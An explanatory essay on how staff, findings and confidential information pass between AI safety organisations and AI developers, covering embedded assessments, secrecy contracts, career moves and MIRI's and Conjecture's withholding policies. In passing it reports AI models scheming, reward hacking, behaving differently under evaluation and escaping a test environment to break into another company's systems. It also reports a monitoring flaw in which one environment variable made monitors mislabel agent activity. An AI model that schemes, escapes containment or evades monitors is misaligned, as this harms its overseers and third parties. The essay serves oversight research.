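# Controlling the flow of information and staff between AI safety organisations and AI developers

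## What passes between AI safety groups and AI developers

AI developers are companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI safety groups are organisations outside those companies that research, forecast or test the risks of AI. METR and Apollo Research, for example, test models and examine how developers handle them, while Epoch AI gathers data on AI progress and forecasts its course. Staff, research findings and confidential information all move between safety groups and developers. Safety groups, developers and governments have all tried to restrict parts of this exchange through employment contracts, secrecy agreements, decisions not to publish and social pressure, but they do not all want to restrict the same parts.

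The two kinds of organisation overlap. Developers also employ a small number of safety researchers, who do much of what the outside groups do, looking for dangerous behaviour in models and trying to train it away. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the companies' staffing and concluded that the people working on safety might all fit on one plane.

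It is also unclear which outside bodies count as safety groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations whose staff are to examine its models and safeguards from the inside: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and the commercial company Goodfire. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set up an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture. Accenture's staff may end up doing the same job as an AI safety group, though few people would call the firm one.

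Anyone can query a model that is already on sale, but an outside safety group needs the developer's permission to test a model before release or to read the records of what it did inside the company. Kalkar and colleagues say independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely decide what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public hears. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

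Early in 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that evaluators rarely or never saw a model's training data, its internals or its chain of thought, which is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. That has begun to change. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer, meaning one in which an outside group's staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Companies still set the terms of access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported safety researchers' complaints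 that the resulting programme falls far short.

### People, findings and confidential facts

Three things pass between safety groups and developers, and each of them passes both ways.

Staff moves are the most visible exchange between AI safety groups and AI developers. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. One reason he gave, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), was that nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier of AI. Paul Christiano, whose background is in AI safety, moved in the other direction in September, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by critics of OpenAI, suggests the appointment may be a public relations move. Board members oversee the company and do not build models,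 so this is a mild example. Safety advocates worry more about moves into commercial AI work, such as when staff left Epoch AI in 2025 to found the start-up Mechanize.

Safety groups pass research findings to developers when they test the developers' methods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several joint projects with OpenAI. One tested OpenAI's training to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Another showed that models behave differently when they are aware they are being evaluated. Findings also pass from developers to safety groups. Anthropic has reported on "Hacker-Opus", a model that had learned to chase reward. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work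 at the research organisation GovAI, use that result to argue that outsiders should also check developers' models.

Confidential information mostly flows from the developer to the safety group. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives Transluce's staff six weeks, from early December 2026, with a handful of OpenAI models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They may read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and some of the unpublished tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. OpenAI, in turn, sees Transluce's confidential draft report before the public does. It also has a redaction right, a contractual power to ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

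In practice the three flows are hard to separate. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on) caused the company's systems to mislabel the activity of its internal AI agents, so Anthropic's monitors would probably miss that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A rule aimed at any one of the flows would have affected the other two, because the evaluator received confidential facts, the developer received a finding, and a person presumably left with a better sense of how such systems break.

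### Terms

That better sense of how systems break is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that lies in people's skill and judgement and is hard to write down. Charnock and colleagues contrast it with explicit knowledge, such as the details of a developer's research strategy or of how it builds its models. Their examples of tacit knowledge include how engineers approach security problems and how they get better performance out of AI agents. The difference matters for control because a company can block the transfer of a document but not of a person's judgement.

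A *trade secret* is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A method for training a model more cheaply could be one. Because protection depends on these steps, a developer has a reason to bind everyone who sees the information to secrecy, including evaluators it trusts.

The usual way to bind people to secrecy is a *confidentiality agreement*, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, which is a contract not to disclose specified information. People often confuse it with a *non-disparagement clause*, a promise not to criticise a present or former employer. Someone who has signed only an NDA may call the company reckless as long as they reveal no protected information, but the same remark may breach a non-disparagement clause even if every fact behind it is already public.

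Other terms restrict where a person can work. A *non-compete clause* is a promise not to work for a competitor for a set time after leaving. During *garden leave*, the employer keeps paying a departing employee, who may not start work elsewhere until the leave ends. The employee's knowledge becomes outdated in the meantime, which happens quickly in AI.

A *cooling-off period* is a set time after leaving one role during which a person may not take another that conflicts with it, whether or not the two employers compete. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should have to wait before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its rivals. Bank supervision and auditing already use such periods. The idea leaves open who would pay the person during the wait, which may be the question that matters most to that person.

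### Four reasons for control

Some people in AI safety fear that their work speeds up AI progress by producing capability-relevant knowledge. This is any knowledge that helps someone build more powerful AI, whatever purpose it was gained for. The fear seems reasonable, because an evaluator has to get the best out of a model to find out what it can do, and a product team is trying to do the same. Benton thinks that merely keeping AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and anyone who agrees has reason to scrutinise any help developers receive.

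For people who want slower AI, even help that concerns only safety can have a drawback. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said afterwards that the incident had temporarily slowed its model development. Charnock and colleagues count sparing developers such setbacks among the benefits of embedded assessment, but someone who wants slower AI could count it as a disadvantage. Waiting for break-ins would be a strange way to slow AI down, but the example shows how hard it is to make a developer safer without also making it faster.

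Developers want to protect trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. A rival that learned a developer's methods could presumably avoid some of that expense. The report accepts intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security as legitimate reasons for a developer to withhold information about its training data. Evaluators on the premises make secrecy harder, because they may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their task.

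Outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy has good reasons or bad ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that silence about training data can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Disciplining staff raises a similar doubt. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 warned that colleagues might now hesitate to work with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026).

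Evaluators, and the members of the public who rely on them, want findings that the developer has not shaped. An evaluator has some reason to go easy on a company if they hope to work there, need its permission for the next assessment or have made friends among its staff. This is why there is interest in cooling-off periods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and who pays for evaluations. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the team. People with this motive want to restrict the movement of staff and money but want more information to come out of the companies.

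Governments are concerned about national security, and Bengio and colleagues observe that they increasingly treat AI development as a matter of economic and strategic importance. An official who sees it that way cares most about information leaving the country, and considers a leak through a small nonprofit as bad as a leak through a developer. The leak through the nonprofit may also be more likely, if its security is weaker. Charnock and colleagues warn that attackers who got hold of an evaluator's remote access could potentially steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), remove its safety controls or plant a hidden way in. But governments also want information themselves, and several have called for safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, all of which require disclosure.

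### How the motives conflict

A rule that stops a harmful flow of information or staff can easily stop a useful one. For example, both developers and defenders of independence have reason to like cooling-off periods, but these also limit people's careers and so make it harder to recruit evaluators from an already small pool. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past ties to a leading developer would be impractical and undesirable. A general ban on moving between developers and safety groups would have kept Benton out of METR, where experience of how a developer works internally must be a good part of a recruit's value.

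Withholding research has a similar drawback. A safety group that keeps its findings from developers, for fear of speeding them up, also withholds what they need to fix problems. For example, Anthropic was able to fix the flaw in its monitoring on METR's advice only because METR shared that advice.

Confidentiality keeps evidence from the public. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about these models, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Transluce may say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research has secured a right to explain the conditions and limits of its own work at OpenAI. These rights are worth having because they let readers know that something is missing, even if readers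 can't tell what it is.

Security measures can also damage evaluators' independence. A developer that escorts evaluators, supplies their laptops and inspects their notes is well protected against leaks, but it also has considerable influence over what they can later prove. Charnock and colleagues recommend a balance and admit that too much control over notes and records could undermine an assessment's credibility.

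Evaluators' need for access does not always conflict with developers' need for security. Working on the developer's premises can give an evaluator deeper access than a remote connection would, and give the developer tighter physical security. An evaluator under strong enough restrictions on later employment might also be a smaller threat to trade secrets than the developer's own engineers, who may be able to go straight to a competitor.

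## How staff move and what knowledge goes with them

In the best-known move by AI staff, a group of senior people left OpenAI between December 2020 and February 2021 because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, name eight of them, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research; Tom Brown, lead author on the paper about its language model GPT-3; and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks. The group included people who had made OpenAI's models powerful as well as people known for safety work. Because of that mixture, people still cite the case when they argue about whether those concerned with safety should work for developers.

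Others later left OpenAI for its competitors. Jan Leike, who co-led the team meant to keep future, more powerful AI under control, resigned in May 2024. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic the same month. Lazzaro (2024) points out in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that his new job sounded almost identical to his old one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and by February 2025 was chief scientist of a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, had founded it with several people who had worked on the later training stages of GPT-4o. Three of those people returned to OpenAI together in January 2026.

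Fletcher and Khan map about 60 people and 40 organisations, with OpenAI at the centre. They chose people in leading roles, so the map can't show how often ordinary engineers move. They also see a pattern of safety-minded staff leaving OpenAI while commercially minded staff stay or return. This is partly true, but several safety researchers have joined OpenAI.

Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023 and later joined OpenAI to work on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Tomek Korbak has worked at Anthropic, at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies and tests advanced models) and at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, then led a team at the UK institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. All three describe their work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter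 they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them.

Some researchers leave AI developers to work on safety elsewhere. Joe Benton moved from Anthropic to METR, and at about the same time Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research. Both had raised concerns about increasingly capable systems, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Benton thinks competition pushes leading companies to all spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. He hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible, and that companies' incentives will then change. He published these reasons for leaving sooner than he had planned because another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned that week with a public warning about human extinction.

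Many people enter the field through training programmes. MATS, one of the largest, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and roughly 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS has about 446 alumni, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with one of the programme's directors. Such programmes also introduce people to developers. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes a cohort of 36 scholars who visited Google DeepMind's London offices during their fellowship.

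### How many people move

Nobody appears to have counted staff moves between safety groups and developers, though economists have used large databases of online career profiles to count moves by AI workers in general.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to track how AI workers moved at listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They classed a job as AI work if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, and recorded a move whenever someone left such a job for a company with a different parent. Hiring became more concentrated, with the 10% of firms that hired the most taking 55.8% of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022.

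The leading firms changed fairly often, though. Li and colleagues ranked firms with PageRank, which gives a firm a high score if it attracts workers from other high-scoring firms. In the United States, about 73% of firms in the top tenth stayed there the next year, compared with about 90% when they ranked firms by the moves of all other workers.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used a similar database of US careers from 2010 to 2023 and found about 1.2 million AI workers, or 0.2% of the people in it. Of the 3,502 listed companies in their sample, 2,189 had hired AI workers from other organisations.

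These studies are large, but they leave out most of the organisations that matter here. Li and colleagues include only listed companies, so OpenAI, Anthropic and every safety group are missing. Google DeepMind does not appear separately because the study treats a parent company and its subsidiaries as one firm. Wang and colleagues include people leaving private companies and universities, but measure the effects only on listed companies. Most of the workers are also in jobs far removed from frontier research. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central American firms in Li and colleagues' ranking.

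Surveys of MATS alumni are the nearest thing to a count of where people trained in AI safety go. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covers 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities", though two more chose it too late to be included in the statistics. One of the three gave their job as "Pretraining team at Anthropic", and pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities.

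The 1.4% figure is reassuring only if the alumni who didn't reply resemble those who did. Someone who went from a safety fellowship to a capabilities team might prefer not to fill in the form. The answers also describe the kind of work but not the employer, so they don't distinguish a safety researcher at Anthropic from one at METR.

A later survey is even harder to use. MATS received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025. Its results table lists 94% of one 18-person cohort at an AI safety organisation and 100% of the same cohort at a frontier lab. Both figures can be right only if the two categories overlap almost completely. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer. These numbers cannot show what share of people who train in AI safety end up at developers, or how many of those work on making models more capable.

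### What people take with them

Some of what a departing employee knows is written down, for example in code, training data and the settings for a training run. A confidentiality agreement works best for this kind of knowledge because the employer can say exactly what is secret, and copying tends to leave traces. The agreement also forbids passing on details the employee merely remembers, but that kind of breach is much harder to detect.

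Wang and colleagues argue that much of AI expertise is tacit knowledge, the habits and rules of thumb that people pick up by running experiments and seeing what breaks. The founders of Thinking Machines Lab must have had a good deal of it. Fletcher and Khan stress that the new company brought together people with hands-on knowledge of how OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4o. OpenAI could forbid them to reuse its code or reveal its methods, but they would still know how to do the work. Fletcher and Khan think that this knowledge may have sped up the new company's progress, though they do not measure the effect.

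The founding of Anthropic shows that staff may take valuable knowledge with them even when little of it is secret. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, had worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. According to Fletcher and Khan, this work became the basis of Anthropic's strategy. OpenAI had published the research, so a confidentiality agreement would not have protected it. Anthropic presumably had an advantage because its founders knew how to apply the results and were confident enough in them to build a company on them.

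Staff who move also remember what failed. Suppose a developer spends three months and a great deal of computing power on a training method that doesn't work. A former employee who now works for a competitor can save the competitor those three months by suggesting a different method. A contract can forbid the employee to describe the failed experiment, but it can hardly stop them from avoiding the method that failed. None of the studies here measures how much this knowledge is worth, but it may be worth a lot in AI, where a single large experiment can be very expensive.

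Staff also take their contacts with them when they move. A new employer can restrict what they tell outsiders, but they already know whom to call and whom to trust. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had started a position paper with researchers from across the industry on why developers should preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. At OpenAI, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to protect that ability, and Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

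All of this applies when someone leaves a developer for a safety group. Anthropic can hold Benton to a promise not to reveal its secrets, but he will still know which questions an evaluator ought to ask. A developer that wants good evaluations has little reason to object to that.

### Learning by hiring

Economists call it *learning by hiring* when a company gains knowledge by recruiting people who learned it elsewhere. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary information technology. Wang and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate by Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt that when companies hire experienced IT workers from firms that invest heavily in IT, the productivity gain is worth 20–30% of what those firms earned from their own investment.

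Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in AI. For each company, they calculated the share of staff who worked on AI at the organisations it had hired AI workers from, giving more weight to organisations that had supplied more people. They then tested whether companies for which this share was higher had higher sales than their materials, capital and labour would predict. The estimated elasticity was about 0.005, which means that doubling the share was associated with roughly a third of a percent more in sales. Wang and colleagues argue that this small effect is still impressive because AI workers are so few. Relative to the size of the workforce involved, they estimate that it is two to three times the effect of ordinary IT workers.

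Well-run companies may simply be better at recruiting from AI-heavy places, so the apparent effect of hiring from those places could instead reflect good management. Wang and colleagues tried to address this by using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses, which affect how easily workers can leave but presumably have little to do with how good the hiring company is. The estimated effect remained positive and grew larger, and they sensibly rely only on its direction.

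They also report that companies gain mainly by hiring from "flat" organisations, those with few layers of management. This result deserves less weight because their measure of flatness seems to capture size more than flatness. They divide the number of employees by the number of levels, which their method caps at twelve. A company with 120,000 employees and twelve levels would score 10,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and five levels would score 10. The finding therefore may not mean that small, informal AI labs pass on especially valuable knowledge.

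Li and colleagues looked at what investors think a company is worth. A rise of one standard deviation in a company's position in the AI hiring network was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value the next year, after they allowed for the size of its workforce and its assets. Companies that moved sharply up the network were worth about 10% more, on average, in the following years than similar companies that did not. The evidence for higher earnings was weaker. Knowledge that new staff bring could explain the difference in value, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that good prospects could also explain it by attracting both workers and investors.

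Hiring does not guarantee that a company learns anything. Wang and colleagues point to Meta, which reportedly offered leading AI researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025 and laid off more than 600 people from its AI division that October.

Overall, the economic evidence makes it likely that hiring AI workers transfers useful knowledge. It gives very little information about how much a developer gains from one exceptional researcher, and none about how much the developer gains from someone who spent three years at a safety group.

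### Whether safety-minded people should join developers

Supporters of joining developers point out that the important decisions are made there, and that it is better for careful people to take part in them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter contains some evidence for this. They helped outsiders investigate a serious incident, and Wang coined the term "pacing", which a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees later made popular. Employees' warnings may also carry unusual weight, because a company would find it awkward to dismiss its own experts as ignorant. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that some key people still at Anthropic publicly agreed that the race between AI developers could end in disaster.

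Even a resignation carries weight only because the person once worked at the company. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. An outsider with the same opinions would probably have had a smaller audience.

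Supporters of training programmes also argue that a programme can be worthwhile even if half its graduates go on to make AI more capable, because the safety workforce is so much smaller. To use invented numbers, if 2,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on safety, and a programme trains 100 more who split evenly between the two, the capabilities workforce grows by 2.5% and the safety workforce by 50%. This argument assumes that the balance between the two kinds of work is what matters. Someone who thinks that safety research mainly needs more time will object to anything that brings powerful AI closer, even by a little.

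Critics of joining developers say that safety-minded people who do so bring talent and respectability to a dangerous race. Their best example is Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan credit it with real safety research, including Olah's work on the insides of models, but conclude that its success sped up the competition its founders had partly hoped to moderate. A reputation for safety also helps with recruitment. Lazzaro suggested in 2024 that Anthropic was gaining staff because it seemed more careful than OpenAI, and that engineers as well as safety researchers might choose employers on this basis. If so, safety staff could speed up a developer by improving its reputation, even if they never work on its models.

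Safety staff may also have limited power to change the companies they work for. Leike's team at OpenAI lasted less than a year, and Lazzaro writes that the company never gave the team the resources it had promised. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped, because less conscientious people may replace them if they leave, but they may take part in enormous harm if they stay.

Much of the disagreement is about whether someone else would have done the same work. If a developer would fill a post anyway, a careful person who takes it adds little to the speed of AI progress and may do the job more responsibly. This is a reasonable defence for many individual safety researchers, but a much weaker one for founding a company, because nobody else was about to start Anthropic with the same people. Those people might have stayed at OpenAI and improved its models, so their departure did not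 add all of their work to the race. But it did add a well-funded competitor, and the case that safety-minded people have accelerated AI is stronger here than for any ordinary hire.

How a move might help safety also depends on the job. A researcher who joins a developer to test its models can cite those tests as a contribution to safety. The MATS graduate on Anthropic's pretraining team would have to contribute less directly, for example by influencing colleagues or by later moving into safety work with better knowledge of how developers build models. Either could happen, but the surveys do not follow people for long enough to show how often.

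## Safety research withheld from developers

AI safety groups have little say over where their former staff go, but they can decide what to publish. Some have withheld research because they feared it would help developers build more powerful AI. They call such research an *information hazard*, or infohazard, meaning information that can do harm if it spreads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified such harms in a 2011 paper.

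Some physicists held back papers on nuclear fission for a similar reason in 1939 and 1940. In AI safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the start-up Conjecture both explained in detail how they withheld research, and both later reported how that research went.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment since about 2003. In 2017 it began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the process developers use to train neural networks through many small corrections. It hoped to find a method whose results people could understand and direct. In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

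This reversed the normal practice of publishing unless there is a reason not to. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called it the most extreme reaction yet, in a field where people routinely post their papers online.

Soares worried that nobody could predict what a theoretical insight would lead to, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that users know how large an error might be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's ideas were like that, MIRI ought to spread them widely. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, and ideas like that might speed up AI many years later. Since Soares could not tell which kind MIRI would produce, he favoured a delay, possibly a very long one.

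He conceded that this argument is weaker if powerful AI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how developers build it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close powerful AI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was near.

His other reasons had little to do with developers. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy would let them discuss ideas with colleagues first and consider safety only before making the ideas public. They would also spend less time explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders, few of whom seemed interested.

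Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess recruits, get less scientific feedback and give donors less to judge it by. Other researchers would have less time to build on its findings and might waste effort rediscovering them. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. He did not mention secrecy as a cause, but it could have contributed, since outside critics sometimes spot flaws in a theory before its inventors do. Donors still gave MIRI more than $6 million that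 year.

MIRI kept most of its other research undisclosed too. Thomas Kwa, who worked there from September 2022 to September 2023, describes the effects in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023). Soares mentored Kwa's team but would not tell it most of his detailed ideas, because he thought they were too close to capabilities insights. The fear was that his and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI. Kwa came to think they had too little evidence for this and should have shared more.

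By Kwa's account, the team could share its own ideas at its discretion but needed Soares's approval to share his. The project was meant to help the team absorb Soares's way of thinking, so they often could not tell whose idea something was. They would have needed a long discussion before telling an outsider anything, which discouraged them from trying. When they eventually talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

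Kwa also blames the team's inexperience and its difficulty communicating with Soares, and a colleague who joined in May 2023 objected to the overall impression Kwa gave. But the lost criticism is an example of a drawback Soares had predicted.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture, a London company founded to work on alignment, developed a more formal system. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applies only to information that could speed up AI development, so staff may not use it to hide something merely embarrassing. The policy covers code and techniques that train neural networks faster. It also covers Conjecture's interest in techniques others have already published, since revealing that interest might draw attention to the techniques.

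When a project starts, its leader meets an "appointed infohazard coordinator", who is Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy. They discuss what the project covers, who already knows about it and what exists in writing, and then choose one of three levels:

- *Secret*: only people named on a written list may know. The list can include outsiders.
- *Private*: members of stated groups may know, such as the staff of another safety organisation.
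- *Public*: anyone may know.

A new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Anyone may ask for secrecy, and Leahy needs a good reason to refuse.

A project member who wants to let another person into a secret consults the project's leader and then tells everyone on the list. If someone objects, Leahy decides. He can also veto a person everyone else accepts. Leahy and every member must agree to move a project from secret to private. Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree to make a private project public. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, among others, as trusted outsiders.

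Conjecture asks staff to sign confidentiality agreements that repeat these rules, and it will immediately dismiss anyone who deliberately breaks them. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate. If he is the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour decides instead.

Conjecture justified the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. It falls to 21% if each person has a 95% chance, and to 4% at 90%. The calculation simplifies by treating each person's behaviour as independent, but it shows why even a trustworthy staff will probably leak something that everyone knows.

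Conjecture acknowledged in the policy that secrecy put a strain on employees. Many of its staff were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues, and those on secret projects could not discuss their work with most of them. Conjecture thought that stressed or isolated people were more likely to leak, so it considered giving them some non-secret work or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project. It guaranteed neither, and its default was to avoid employing people who found secrets hard to keep.

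Four months after publishing the policy, Conjecture judged in *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. No other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, and Conjecture knew of only one that had privately adopted one. Meanwhile, developers kept releasing more capable models. Conjecture decided to publish its harmless work faster and with less polish, partly to attract criticism, but kept its rules on hazardous research. Eight months is too short to judge a research programme, and Conjecture did not blame secrecy for the poor results.

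Outsiders had trouble judging the research. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, by two anonymous authors, complains that Conjecture withheld details of its plan for "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps. The critics could not tell whether the plan was promising. They suggested that Conjecture show it to a few trusted researchers, which the company's own rules would have allowed.

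The critics also worried about Leahy's power. He alone could see every project, while other employees might not know that some projects existed. Staff would therefore struggle to challenge the company's strategy, or even to notice if Conjecture was itself making AI more dangerous. Leahy's sole access seems a more serious problem than the division into three levels, which the critics compare to ordinary practice at hedge funds. Giving full access to a second person, chosen by someone other than the chief executive, would have reduced the problem with little loss of secrecy.

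### Why a safety group might withhold research

Findings in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can serve both safety and capabilities. Discovering why a model makes a certain kind of mistake may give researchers a way to catch it, but could also hint at how to build a better model. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), which opposes withholding, quotes several people who worry about this. Soares supported interpretability research but encouraged researchers to keep it closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of the research group Convergence Analysis suggested choosing safer topics or sharing results only with selected people.

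Evaluation methods are also useful for both safety and product development, since evaluators and product teams both want to get a model's best performance. A hard new test also gives developers a target. The usual example among training methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

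Some people would withhold even very useful safety research, because they think time matters more than the amount of work done. *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four tasks that each take 25 years, however many people help. If powerful AI is 26 years away, a discovery that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 years of shared work, because the four tasks can no longer be finished in time. The logic is sound, but few papers could bring powerful AI forward by anything like two years. If the discovery brought it only a week closer, there would still be time to finish the four tasks.

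A group that withholds a finding can also publish it later, but it cannot take back a finding it has published. One reply to the 2023 essay applies this to ideas that developers are bound to discover on the way to powerful AI. A safety researcher who has such an idea can keep quiet, go on thinking about it and discuss it freely once someone else publishes it. This works well only if the related safety research can be finished in the time left after the idea comes out.

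### What withholding costs

The 2023 essay argues that withholding alignment research from developers gives up a real benefit in exchange for a minor slowdown. It also argues that researchers can't avoid the problem by choosing harmless topics, because anyone who works out how to build an aligned general intelligence will have learned something about building a general intelligence. Researchers who avoid everything relevant to capabilities may therefore avoid the approaches that would have worked.

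This argument is persuasive for methods that developers could use now, such as a test for deception. It is less persuasive against MIRI's policy, because developers had no practical use for MIRI's unfinished theory at the time. The essay also treats the alignment community as more uniform than it is, as the reply points out.

Safety researchers need each other's results too, including the failures. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* lists as a problem that, in some research areas, nobody outside MIRI really knew what MIRI had tried or why it hadn't worked. A newcomer could spend a year on an approach that MIRI had already abandoned. Keeping failures secret seems especially wasteful, although a detailed account of a failure can contain ideas useful to developers.

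As a compromise, Kwa proposes working openly until a project starts to produce impressive results, then making it private. He thinks a breakthrough is unlikely to come all at once, so a group would probably have some warning. It would also get criticism at the start, when it most needs it. The weakness, which Soares identified with his example of probability theory, is that an early idea may turn out to be dangerous long after publication. But for a team with little experience and no results, as Kwa's was, losing criticism is a much more likely harm.

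### A publication decision with invented numbers

Suppose a safety group finds a way to detect deception inside a model, and the same finding would help developers train models more cheaply. The numbers here are invented. If developers adopted the method for safety, the benefit would be 10 points. The group estimates a 30% chance of this, so the expected benefit of publishing is 3 points.

The resulting acceleration would do 8 points of harm if nobody else were about to publish. The group thinks there is a 50% chance that someone else will publish the finding soon, in which case its own paper would add almost no harm. The expected harm is therefore 8 × (1 − 0.5) = 4, and the group should withhold the paper.

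| Estimates | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original estimates | 3 | 4 | Withhold |
| 50% chance of adoption | 5 | 4 | Publish |
| 20% chance that someone else publishes | 3 | 6.4 | Withhold |
| 90% chance that someone else publishes | 3 | 0.8 | Publish |

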